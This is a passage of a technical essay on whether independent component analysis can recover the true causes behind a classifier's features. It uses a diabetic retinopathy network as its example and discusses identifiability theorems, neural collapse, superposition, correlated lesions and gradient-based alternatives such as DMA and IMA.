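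The causes in this model are not independent in the sense that ICA requires. Their squares add up to one, so if one cause equals 1, all the others must be 0. The model also has no preferred axes, because rotating the causes and the class vectors together leaves every formula unchanged. With two causes and many evenly spaced classes, the images form a uniform ring. The excess kurtosis is then −1.5 in every direction, so ICA has no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. The theorem gives the linear form that ICA needs, but in a setting where ICA may be unable to recover the causes.

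Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, also consider the opposite direction, in which the causes determine the label, as when a person labels a photograph. The causes can have any distribution, but the true class scores must be weighted sums of them. At the lowest cross-entropy,

f = As + ν(s),

where the last layer does not respond to ν(s), which can be nonlinear or arbitrary. The cubed feature is an example of ν. The rank of A, meaning the number of separate directions in which it preserves the causes, equals the number of directions in which the differences between class scores depend on them. This is at most the number of classes minus one. If the network has fewer features than that, the best features are generally nonlinear. In simulations with eight such directions, a nonlinear feature extractor achieved a lower loss than a linear one with two, four or six features, and both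 came close to zero with eight or ten.

Together with Comon's theorem, this result justifies ICA more firmly than the 2018 argument does. If the causes are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and the class scores depend on them in as many directions as there are causes, then ICA can recover the causes from the features. The analyst must first project the features onto the directions that the last layer uses, which removes ν(s). De la Torre and colleagues applied ICA to all 64 features without this step.

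### How close trained networks come

The theorems apply to perfect training on unlimited data. Reizinger and colleagues measured how close real training comes to this ideal by fitting a linear map from the features of simulated classifiers to the true causes. The table gives R², the percentage of the causes' variance that the map predicts on new data. The standard setting has five causes, 100 classes and κ = 10, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

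| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| Standard | 99.8 |
| 10 causes | 97.2 |
| 20 causes | 82.1 |
| 10 classes | 97.5 |
| Tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5 |
| Gaussian distribution within classes | 99.6 |
| Heavy-tailed (Laplace) distribution within classes | 85.4 |

The largest drop comes from making the classes tighter, which makes them easier to tell apart. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that coarse features are then enough to bring the loss close to its minimum, after which training makes little further progress. A classifier can therefore be very accurate and still recover the causes less well. Heavy tails make causes easier for ICA to separate, but in the heavy-tailed row they made the features less linear.

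They then trained networks to predict the category of an object in several sets of mostly computer-generated images, and tried to predict other causes of the images from the networks' features with a linear model. With a ResNet18 network, the correlation between true and predicted values ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. It was 0.99 for object size in the Shapes 3D images, compared with 0.21 for a linear prediction from the raw pixels. The lowest correlation, 0.71, was for one position coordinate in photographs of a real object, where the linear prediction captured about half of the variance.

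The theorem cannot explain all of these successes. The dSprites dataset has only three shapes, so for a network that classifies shape, the theorem's guarantee covers at most two causes. Yet scale and both position coordinates were readable, with correlations of 0.92 or more, although none of them determines the shape. The network's design may preserve such causes whatever the labels are. A comparison with untrained networks would help test this, but for these images Reizinger and colleagues compared the trained network only with pixels.

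For photographs from ImageNet, Reizinger and colleagues used human annotations of 17 properties, such as whether an image is unusually dark. Linear classifiers on the features of two standard networks predicted most of the properties significantly better than chance. This is weak evidence for f = Ds, which implies nearly perfect prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that the properties are probably not the true causes.

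Leemann and colleagues tested ICA on a small classifier with six features, trained to sort Shapes 3D images into eight classes defined by four causes: object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They scored the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each component predicts exactly one cause and each cause has exactly one component. When the causes were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.65, compared with 0.34 for PCA and 0.29 for the individual features. Even in this favourable case, ICA's components were far from a perfect match to the causes.

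### What five grades can support

The number of classes limits how many causes each theorem can cover. The table applies the limits to a classifier with five grades.

| Result | Most causes with five grades | Main assumption about causes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Morioka, with grades instead of time segments | 4 | Independent causes, whose distributions change with the grade in a simple way |
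| Hyvärinen and colleagues, more complex case | 2 | Independent causes within each grade, and training on shuffled labels |
| Reizinger and colleagues | 4 | Causes clustered on a sphere, and equally common grades |
| Zhou and Klindt | 4 | True class scores that are weighted sums of the causes |

The retinopathy scale alone refers to at least six findings, from microaneurysms to bleeding in front of the retina, and the camera and lighting add more causes. Training fixes four directions at best. If the differences between the grades' scores all depend on overall severity, it fixes only one, and everything else in the features can take any form. That would fit the study's finding that one component followed lesions in general.

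The condition that all grades be equally common matters less. Three quarters of the training photographs had grade 0, but Zhou and Klindt find that unequal frequencies only add a constant to each class score, so their main results still hold.

The choice of training loss is a more serious problem. The proofs assume that the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which follows from minimising cross-entropy, but de la Torre and colleagues trained their network to maximise kappa. A network gets the highest kappa by putting all its probability on one grade for each photograph, even if two grades are plausible. For the grade 3 photograph in their paper, the network's score for grade 3 exceeds its score for grade 4 by 44 points, which corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1. No doctor could be that certain, so these score differences are not the true ones that the theorems need.

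An analyst could instead test for linear form directly by counting the lesions of each type in a few hundred photographs and fitting a linear regression from the features to the counts. The regression will show how well a weighted sum of the features predicts each count. An easier test, which needs no counts, is to train the network twice from different random weights and try to predict one network's features linearly from the other's. If both networks hold the same causes in linear form, this prediction will be accurate, so a poor fit rules that out. A good fit is less informative, because both networks may have learned the same blend of causes, such as the pair made by rotating Gaussian values. *Position* (2025) distinguishes agreement between trained networks (relative identifiability) from recovery of the true causes (absolute identifiability).

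## Causes the features lose or merge

ICA can distinguish images only by differences in their features. If two photographs have the same feature vector, they also have the same component scores, whatever unmixing matrix the analyst uses. A more elaborate method applied to the same features would also give them identical results. If the last hidden layer no longer represents a cause, the analyst can look for it only in an earlier layer.

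### Dropped causes

The network can lose a cause that does not help predict the class without increasing its training loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also discourages features that the last layer does not need. Even a useful cause may disappear from the features if other causes carry the same information about the class.

Images contain a lot of such duplicate information. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, filtered photographs to keep only details of a certain fineness, then trained networks on them. People could not recognise the objects from one range of fine detail, but a network trained on that range still classified about 65 per cent of new ImageNet photographs correctly. Networks trained on the original photographs relied mostly on the part of the data with the largest variance.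 High accuracy therefore does not show that a network has used all the evidence in an image.

When a cause is missing from the features, ICA returns components for whatever is left, with no sign that anything is missing. The contributions are still correct, because a cause that is not in the features cannot have influenced the score. But the cause may still be in the photograph. For example, the eye may have new blood vessels even if no component responds to them.

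To detect a dropped cause, an analyst needs images labeled for that cause. The analyst trains one flexible, nonlinear classifier to predict the cause from the features and another to predict it from an earlier layer. If only the second succeeds, the network has probably dropped the cause between that layer and the features. Linear classifiers are not enough because they can fail even when the cause is still present in nonlinear form.

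### Merged causes

The features can merge two causes that affect the class in the same way. Suppose that microaneurysms, s₁, and small haemorrhages, s₂, raise the grade equally, and the features keep only their sum. ICA then returns one component, (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Its value is 1.41 both for an eye with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0 and for an eye with s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 2. The component's contribution to the class score is right in both cases, but labelling the component "microaneurysms" would be wrong for the second eye.

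A regression from the features to the amount of each lesion reveals merging. If the two merged causes are independent and have equal variance, the regression explains half of the variance of each and predicts the same amount of both on every image. The component's heatmaps should also highlight both kinds of lesion. The retinopathy component that reportedly followed lesions in general fits this description.

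The size of the network, like its classes, affects whether features merge. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

### Neural collapse

Merging is most extreme when an image's features encode only its class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that standard training pushes classifiers towards this extreme. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, and continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. During this phase, the feature vectors of each class moved closer to their mean.

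Measured from the average of all images, the class means also approached equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1), so with five classes the angle is about 104 degrees. Measured this way, the means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. The weights of the last layer line up with the means, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

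If the features of a classifier with five equally common grades collapsed completely, every component score would depend only on the grade. The table compares three directions that ICA could choose, with scores scaled to unit variance.

| Direction | Scores of grades 0 to 4 | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 | −1.30 |
| Grade 4 against the rest | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 | 0.25 |
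| Grades 0 and 1 against grades 2 to 4 | −1.22, −1.22, 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | −1.83 |

The last direction is the least Gaussian, so ICA would select it over overall severity. But five grades can be split into a group of two and a group of three in ten ways, all with the same kurtosis. The data therefore give no basis for choosing the split that makes clinical sense over one that separates grades 0 and 3 from the others.

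No two components could be independent either. Suppose one score has a certain value on k of the five grades, and another score has a certain value on l of them. If the scores were independent, both values would occur together on kl/25 of the images. But each grade accounts for a fifth of the images, so this share must be a whole number of fifths. Then kl must be a multiple of 5, which is impossible when k and l are between 1 and 4.

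An explanation based on such components would be circular. If the component "grades 2 to 4" adds six points to the score for grade 3, the reader learns that the network assigned grade 3 because it classed the eye as grade 2, 3 or 4. Two eyes graded 3 for different reasons, one for haemorrhages and the other for beaded veins, would receive the same explanation.

Checking for collapse is easy because it requires only the features and the grades. The analyst divides the variance of the features within grades by their total variance, and a ratio near zero indicates collapse. If the features have collapsed, a histogram of a component's scores would show a few narrow spikes.

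### Ordered and continuous targets

Networks that predict a quantity lose dimensions in a similar way. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that these networks' features shrink to about as many dimensions as the target has. One of their networks, a ResNet34, estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Age is a single number, and nearly all of the variance in the last layers' features lay along one direction. If wrinkles and grey hair both influenced the estimate, they must have done so mainly along that direction.

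The narrowing began before the last hidden layer, so moving ICA back by one layer may not be enough to avoid it. Rangamani and Unal identify the first collapsed layer by the share of variance outside the leading directions, and an analyst could use the same measure to choose a layer for ICA. Rangamani and Unal also found that collapse required weight decay.

Ordered grades lie between separate classes and a continuous quantity. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) cites a proof that in ordinal regression, where a model predicts ranks, the class means fall on a single line in order of rank. The proof covers models that place every image on one scale and divide that scale at thresholds. Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019) trained networks of this type with a loss based on weighted kappa in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*.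 The retinopathy network was also trained on kappa, but it computes five separate class scores, so the proof doesn't cover it.

It is unknown how far the retinopathy network's features collapsed. Complete collapse would have put all their variance in at most four directions, and both the preprint and the thesis report more than four. It would also have kept grades 0 and 1 apart in the plots. The network was trained differently from those of Papyan and colleagues, who used cross-entropy, equal numbers of images per class and no altered copies of the images.

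Even if the collapse is only partial, differences between grades could dominate the directions with the most variance, which are the ones an analyst usually keeps for ICA. The three components might then describe mainly the grades. One of them might follow overall severity, and its map would highlight lesions of every type. Measuring how much each component score varies among eyes of the same grade would help to settle this, but neither the preprint nor the thesis reports it.

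### More causes than dimensions

A layer may also hold more causes than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a space can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The causes interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are present in any image.

The smallest example has three causes and two features:

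f₁ = s₁ + s₃ and f₂ = s₂ + s₃.

Suppose three independent causes, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each equal 1 on 5 per cent of images and 0 on the rest, and produce two features, f₁ = s₁ + s₃ and f₂ = s₂ + s₃. Apart from a constant, a component score is a weighted sum pf₁ + qf₂, which equals ps₁ + qs₂ + (p + q)s₃. Isolating s₁ would require q = 0 and p + q = 0, but then p = 0 too, which removes s₁ from the score. The same argument rules out isolating s₂ or s₃.

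Standard ICA returns at most as many components as there are dimensions, so here it returns two blends of the causes. Kurtosis cannot determine which blends, because after whitening the directions of the three causes are 60 degrees apart, and the kurtosis of a score is half that of a single cause in every direction. Other measures of non-Gaussianity may single out one direction, but the argument about p and q applies to them too.

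The blends distort the explanation of a single image. If the class score is 2f₁ − f₂, it equals 2s₁ − s₂ + s₃. Compared with an image that has none of the causes, an image with only the third cause should have a single contribution of +1. The two features instead contribute +2 and −1, as if one thing counted for the class and another against it. Using two components does not solve this in principle, because neither corresponds to s₃.

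One sign of superposition is dependence that no rotation can remove. In this example, the average of y₁²y₂² for the two component scores is about 3.5 after any rotation, but it would be 1 if the scores were independent. Causes that tend to occur together can also raise this average, so a high average alone is not proof of superposition.

An extension called overcomplete ICA allows the mixing matrix to have more columns than rows. It works in two steps:

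1. It estimates the direction of each cause. If the causes varied in strength, the images containing just one of them would lie along three lines in a plot of f₁ against f₂, pointing towards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).
2. It infers the causes in each image. No matrix can do this, because D has no inverse, so the method needs an extra rule, usually a preference for few active causes.

An image with the features (1, 1) contains either the third cause alone or the first and second together. The rule selects the third cause, which is correct for 19 out of 20 such images. For the other one, the explanation includes an absent cause and omits two present ones. If each cause occurred in half of the images, the rule would be no better than guessing. Sparse autoencoders, a more recent method, also favor few active causes.

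An analyst can also merge causes that the network keeps separate. If ten causes occupy ten dimensions and the analyst keeps only three directions before running ICA, the ten causes must share those three. The analyst can fix this by keeping more directions, which would not fix superposition in the network itself.

### How mixed real neurons are

For a long time, polysemantic neurons were the main evidence that superposition is common. Anthropic (2023) concluded from them that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Work from late 2026 disputes that conclusion, but most of it concerns language models.

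For image classifiers, the new evidence comes mainly from Cammarata's improved InceptionV1, which is broadly interpretable in all its layers, not only the last. Cammarata also re-examined a well-known case where neurons for dogs seemed to hide information about cars, and found that no later neuron read the combination back out. However, the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. The result therefore depends on how the network is built, and nobody has done a similar study of the retinopathy network.

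Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count the positive and negative halves of each neuron's range separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap also studied language models, specifically the neurons in their multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each word separately. They examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in a passage about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. By their standard, the neuron contributes one concept. But its value alone does not show which topic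 activated it, so it also merges causes. A low rate of unrelated contributions therefore does not mean that each neuron stands for one cause.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the MLP neurons of another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of these neurons have a single dominant role, although some are polysemantic. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

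That percentage does not guarantee a short explanation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token, a word or piece of a word, to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A list of the neurons behind a single output can therefore be far too long to read, even if every entry has a clear meaning. This does not contradict Cammarata's estimate of 90 per cent, which inneratom-ai had yet to test.

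Whether features are in superposition may also depend on the layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in a language model's residual stream (the running total to which each block adds its output) but not in its MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. ResNet image classifiers also keep a running total, and their last hidden features are its average over positions, so findings about MLP neurons may not carry over to the features ICA would analyse in a ResNet.

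On balance, the new work weakens the case for expecting severe superposition in a modern image classifier. It is weaker evidence against merging, and it does not address neural collapse in networks with only a few classes. If each neuron responds to one cause, each column of D that ICA finds should have large entries for only the few neurons that respond to the same cause. Columns spread evenly over all 64 features would suggest either that the neurons are mixed or that ICA has blended the causes.

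### Causes that follow a curve

A network can preserve all the information about a cause but represent it along a curve instead of a straight line. For example, suppose the direction of the light in a photograph is an angle θ that is equally likely to have any value, and the features are cos θ and sin θ. As the light moves around the object, the feature vector moves around a circle. ICA returns two components for this single cause, and their axes are arbitrary because the feature vectors are spread evenly around the circle. A score of zero on either component fits two opposite directions of light.

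One cause can also appear as two components when the features trace an open curve. If a cause t is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the features are t and t², the features are uncorrelated, and ICA based on kurtosis returns them unchanged apart from centring, sign and scale. If t stands for brightness, the second component has high scores for both very dark and very bright photographs. An analyst might mistake it for a separate cause, such as poor image quality.

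A plot of one component score against the other shows the circle or the parabola. The average of y₁²y₂² also departs from 1, at 0.5 for the circle and about 1.6 for the parabola.

Curved representations occur in practice. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 in Anthropic's research series *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes geometric structure behind a language model's performance on a counting task. Another article in the series treats the assumption that features behave linearly as much more important than the assumption that each feature has one dimension, because most methods could be adapted to features with several dimensions.

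The adaptation for ICA is to group the two components and add their contributions. The sum stays the same however the axes rotate within the plane, so the light's effect on the class score is well defined even though its division between the components is not. This works only if no other cause uses the same plane. With f₁ = s₁ and f₂ = s₂ + s₁², there are only two feature dimensions and the first cause's curve uses both, so the group's contribution would also include the second cause.

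## When causes occur together

Even if a network has kept every cause and its features are an exact linear mixture of them, ICA still requires the causes to be independent, and retinal lesions are not. According to *discussion and pictures of diabetic retinopathy lesions*, a page from the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, microaneurysms and haemorrhages commonly occur together. Hard exudates, which are pale cholesterol deposits, usually come from leaking microaneurysms.

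### How lesions rise and fall together

In *The relationship of diabetic retinopathy severity scales with frequency and surface area* (2023), Esmaeilkhanian, Liu and colleagues outlined the lesions by hand in photographs of 1,520 eyes, 721 of which had no retinopathy. The table gives the average number of lesions per eye for each of the four grades of retinopathy.

| Grade | Eyes | Microaneurysms | Haemorrhages | Hard exudates |
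|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 33 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 365 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 39.6 |
| Severe | 95 | 40.9 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| Proliferative | 306 | 27.5 | 41.0 | 48.6 |

All three counts rise as the disease worsens, up to the severe stage, and then fall. Cuscó, Esteve-Bricullé and colleagues (2024), in *Microvascular Metrics on Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, found the same rise in 2,175 photographs, most of them from EyePACS, the collection used in the 2018 study. They excluded eyes with proliferative disease because treatment may change the number of lesions.

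The averages by grade allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the numbers of microaneurysms and haemorrhages. If the two numbers were unrelated among eyes of the same grade, their correlation over all 1,520 eyes would still be about 0.36, because both averages change with the grade. Without the healthy eyes it would be only about 0.12, so the dependence comes partly from the mix of patients. The true figures could be higher if the two lesions also cluster within a grade, or lower if one lesion can substitute for another, as the alternative criteria for grade 3 allow.

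### Why ICA cannot return correlated causes

ICA whitens the features and then rotates them. The covariance matrix of whitened data is the identity matrix I, and a rotation R turns this into RIRᵀ, which is again I. Every pair of components therefore has a correlation of exactly zero. If two causes have a correlation of 0.6, ICA cannot return both, however many images it has. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) point out in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* that the components of real data are uncorrelated but not fully independent.

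ICA could in principle come close to two such causes. In the closest pair of uncorrelated scores, each score has a correlation of 0.95 with its own cause and 0.32 with the other. Whether ICA finds this pair depends on the shape of the distributions.

Let two lesion types each have the value +1 (present) or −1 (absent), with equal probability, and let them agree on 80 per cent of images. Their correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Whitening along the PCA directions gives their sum and their difference, scaled to unit variance:

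| Lesions (s₁, s₂) | Share of images | Scaled sum | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40% | 1.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 10% | 0 | 2.24 |
| (−1, 1) | 10% | 0 | −2.24 |
| (−1, −1) | 40% | −1.12 | 0 |

The sum measures overall severity, and the difference measures which lesion predominates. The average fourth power of the sum is 0.8 × 1.12⁴ = 1.25, so its excess kurtosis is −1.75. For the difference the average is 0.2 × 2.24⁴ = 5, so its excess kurtosis is +2. Because one of the two scores is always zero, a score at an angle θ from the sum has an excess kurtosis of

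1.25 cos⁴θ + 5 sin⁴θ − 3.

ICA chooses components whose scores are far from Gaussian in either direction, and one criterion it can maximise is the total of the components' squared kurtoses. For the sum and difference, this total is 1.75² + 2² = 7.06. At 45 degrees, where the scores are as close as possible to the two lesions, both kurtoses are −1.44 and the total is 4.1. Under this criterion, ICA therefore returns the sum and difference, which are severity and predominance. The log-cosh contrast is also about twice as large for them.

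When the causes were independent, as in the earlier two-cause example, the correct rotation was 45 degrees. The table shows how the preference changes as the lesions occur together more often.

| Images on which the lesions agree | Correlation | Total for sum and difference | Total at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 52.6 | 0.1 |

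The largest total is always at one of these two positions, and it switches between them at a correlation of about 0.55. Below this threshold, ICA returns slightly blurred versions of the lesions. When the lesions have a correlation of 0.4, each component has a correlation of 0.98 with its own lesion and 0.20 with the other. Above the threshold, the components change abruptly to severity and predominance. The threshold is specific to this example, and for causes with other distributions the switch would happen at a different correlation or not at all. Just above the threshold, the position at 45 degrees is still a local peak, so an algorithm that turns both axes together could stop there on some runs.

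ICA's components are also more dependent on each other than the lesions are. The two lesions share 0.28 bits of mutual information, while the components, severity and predominance, share 0.72 bits. Dropping the zero-correlation requirement would not solve the problem, because a search over all pairs of weighted sums would select the first lesion and the difference, which share 0.20 bits.

### A lesion that gets credit it did not earn

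Suppose that a class score depends on the first lesion alone, y = 5s₁. In terms of the sum and difference,

y = 2.5(s₁ + s₂) + 2.5(s₁ − s₂).

For an eye with both lesions, severity contributes +5 and predominance contributes 0. The total is right. If the second lesion disappeared, severity's contribution would fall to 0, predominance's would rise to +5, and the score would not change. But a reader would naturally conclude from the original contributions that both lesions raised the score.

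This is another possible reason why one component in the retinopathy study followed lesions in general. The network could have kept every lesion type separate, rather than merging them or collapsing its features onto the grades, and ICA could still have returned their shared severity.

Severity and predominance may also be the more useful description. *Distribution of Microaneurysms and Hemorrhages* (Romero-Aroca, Garcia-Curto and colleagues, 2024) mentions another group's hypothesis that retinopathy develops differently in different patients, with leakage dominating in some and blocked vessels in others. If so, a component for the balance between lesion types might reflect a real difference between patients. Showing that it does would require separate evidence, because ICA would return such a component in the example above whether or not the difference had any medical meaning.

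### Replacing independence with conditions on gradients

Leemann and colleagues looked for a way to recover dependent causes. Their first two theorems restate the conditions for PCA and ICA, which concern how the causes vary across images. The other two concern how each cause changes the pixels of a single image, so they apply even when the causes often occur together or are Gaussian.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) uses the gradient of each score, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It requires each cause to affect its own set of pixels. These sets may differ between images but must not overlap within an image. If the feature extractor is also faithful, in the sense explained earlier, any invertible unmixing matrix that gives the scores non-overlapping gradients recovers the causes, up to order, sign and scale.

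A picture with two pixels shows why. The first cause sets the first pixel, the second cause sets the second, and the features are f₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and f₂ = s₁ + 2s₂ as before. The features have gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2), which overlap. The correct scores, (2f₁ − f₂)/3 and (2f₂ − f₁)/3, have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not overlap. The sum and difference of the features have gradients (3, 3) and (1, −1), which overlap, so DMA rejects them even if the two causes agree on 80 per cent of images.

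In practice, Leemann and colleagues search for the unmixing matrix by gradient descent:

1. Compute the gradient of every feature on a sample of images.
2. Mix these gradients with the current unmixing matrix to get one gradient per component.
3. Make all entries positive and scale each gradient to length one.
4. Adjust the matrix to bring the product of every pair of gradients closer to zero.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) leaves out the absolute values in the third step, so the gradients may overlap as long as they are at right angles. This allows more kinds of cause, such as the colour and the width of the same object. Gresele and colleagues introduced the condition for nonlinear ICA in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021). "Independent" here means that the causes act on the image in ways that are not tuned to one another, rather than that they are statistically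 independent. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) explains that the condition can be used to distinguish the true causes from the Darmois construction, the percentile trick that makes a search for independence alone fail.

The weaker condition is not enough by itself. IMA cannot reject the sum and difference on this image because their gradients, (3, 3) and (1, −1), are at right angles. Rejecting them requires a second image on which the sizes of the causes' gradients have a different ratio. If the first cause's score has the gradient (2, 0) there, the gradients of the sum and difference are (6, 3) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles.

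Leemann and colleagues confirmed these predictions on two artificial image sets. The first showed four bars, three that changed brightness and one that moved, so each cause had its own pixels but the gradients always had equal sizes. DMA recovered the causes perfectly on this set, while IMA failed. On the second set, which showed a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, IMA succeeded and DMA failed.

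### What the gradient conditions cost

Independence is a condition on the data, so an analyst can at least check the component scores for leftover dependence. The gradient conditions are harder to check because they concern the unknown process that produced the images. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images do not strictly meet the gradient conditions.

Retinal photographs meet these conditions only partly. Two lesions usually occupy different pixels, which suits DMA, but the camera and lighting affect every pixel, including those in the lesions. The pixels that a small increase in a lesion type would change are also not well defined in an eye that has none, since new haemorrhages, for example, could appear anywhere.

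The network must also be faithful, because dependent causes cannot be recovered from features that have already lost or merged them. Computation time is a smaller drawback. With 20,000 steps, DMA took about 1,140 seconds in one set of experiments, compared with 320 for ICA. With 8,000 steps, it took about as long as ICA and still had the best score in most settings.

### The classifier with linked colours

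The main test on a classifier used the Shapes 3D network described earlier, whose classes depend on four causes. The scoring measure is DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Its disentanglement part starts with a model that predicts each true cause from the component scores. The model supplies a weight for how important each component is for each cause. If Pᵢₖ is the share of component i's importance that goes to cause k, and there are K causes, the component's score is

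1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log Pᵢₖ, with logarithms to base K.

With four causes, a component scores 1 if it is useful for only one, 0.5 if it is equally useful for two, and 0 if it is equally useful for all four. In the example with two lesions, severity and predominance would both score 0, because each is equally informative about both lesions.

To make two causes dependent, the researchers selected images in which the causes tended to have similar values. The parameter s is the spread of the difference between these values, so a smaller s means a stronger link. The researchers fitted each method on the linked images but computed DCI on images with unlinked causes, because on linked images a component that followed one colour would have seemed to predict the other as well.

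| Method | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual features | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

ICA has the highest score without a link, but at s = 0.2 its score has halved and DMA leads, mostly because ICA's score fell. PCA's score is within the margin of error of DMA's there, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.02. ICA recovers somewhat at the strongest link. Leemann and colleagues suggest that the linked pair then behaves almost like a single cause, which leaves three nearly independent causes.

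The columns differ in the network as well as in the data given to ICA, because each link required training a new network. The link was between floor and wall colour according to the paper's main text, but between floor and object colour according to its appendix. In either case, floor colour does not determine the class, but the network can use it as a substitute for the linked colour, which does. Part of ICA's decline may therefore come from changes in the network's features. Comparing methods within a column is safer, because they all worked on the same network.

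### Autoencoders and birds

Leemann and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They trained each of four types on Shapes 3D with each of three linked pairs, for twelve combinations in total. DMA or IMA had the highest DCI in eleven of them. The largest gain over the individual features was from 0.497 to 0.641; ICA reached 0.574 in that case. In the one exception, the individual features scored 0.712 and DMA scored 0.556.

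ICA improved on the individual features in only two of the twelve cases. With FactorVAE, a type of autoencoder, ICA lowered the score from 0.651 to 0.390 even when no causes were linked, so dependence between causes cannot explain that result. One possible reason is that such networks often have nearly Gaussian features, which ICA has difficulty separating.

The advantage of the new methods was smaller on photographs of a moving robot arm. DMA or IMA came first in seven of twelve combinations, and the individual features came first in the other five. All scores were low, at most 0.383. The autoencoder the researchers inspected rebuilt the arm and the objects poorly, so its features may have lacked the information that any of these methods need.

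The most realistic test used a ResNet50 trained to distinguish 200 bird species, with a last hidden layer of 512 features. DCI does not apply because the true causes are unknown. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 components with each method and compared them with 312 annotated attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. They matched each component to the attribute that ranked the species most similarly. The average rank correlations were 0.559 for DMA, 0.535 for IMA, 0.440 for PCA and 0.390 for ICA, which did little better than random directions. The first DMA component ran from black birds to white ones.

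This is the most discouraging result for applying ICA to a real classifier, but dependence may not be the only cause. If ICA ran on all 512 features, it had to estimate 130,816 angles from about 6,000 training photographs, and chance could easily have determined many of them. Reducing the number of directions first would test this. The measure also inflates every method's score, because even a meaningless component will match the closest of 312 attributes fairly well. PCA's first component matched an attribute better than DMA's first (0.789 versus 0.701), and PCA lost its lead only as more components were included.

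### Keeping dependent components together

Another option is independent subspace analysis, which groups dependent causes instead of trying to separate them. The groups should be independent of one another, but components within a group may depend on each other in any way. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a party where several groups of people talk about unrelated topics. People in the same group respond to each other, so their voices are dependent, but each group's conversation is independent of the others.

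When dependent causes are grouped, the axes inside each group are not unique. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* states that, for whitened data, one can recover the groups only up to their order and the contents of each group only up to a rotation. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021) describes the same ambiguity in recordings of a pregnant woman's heartbeat and her baby's. Each heart produces several dependent signals, and no choice of components for one heart is better than another for separating the two hearts.

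For an explanation, the analyst adds up the contributions within each group, as for a cause that follows a curve. Suppose that a class score is 5s₁ + s₂ − 2s₃, where the first two causes are the linked lesions and the third is an independent effect of the camera. For an image with the causes (1, −1, 1), the lesions contribute 5 − 1 = 4. If the lesions are instead described by severity and predominance, these contribute 0 + 4 = 4, so the explanation is "lesions +4, camera −2" either way. The group total doesn't show how much each lesion contributed, but a heatmap for the group could still show where the evidence is.

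A common procedure is to run ordinary ICA first and then group the components that remain dependent. *Separation Theorem* reports that in earlier computer experiments, this worked as well as methods designed to find subspaces directly, and sometimes better. *Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (2019) starts with single components and repeatedly merges the most dependent groups, which allows groups of different sizes. A standard algorithm, fastISA, finds only groups of equal size, so it would be a poor fit for a retinal image with several linked lesions and one unrelated camera effect.

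### Measuring the leftover dependence

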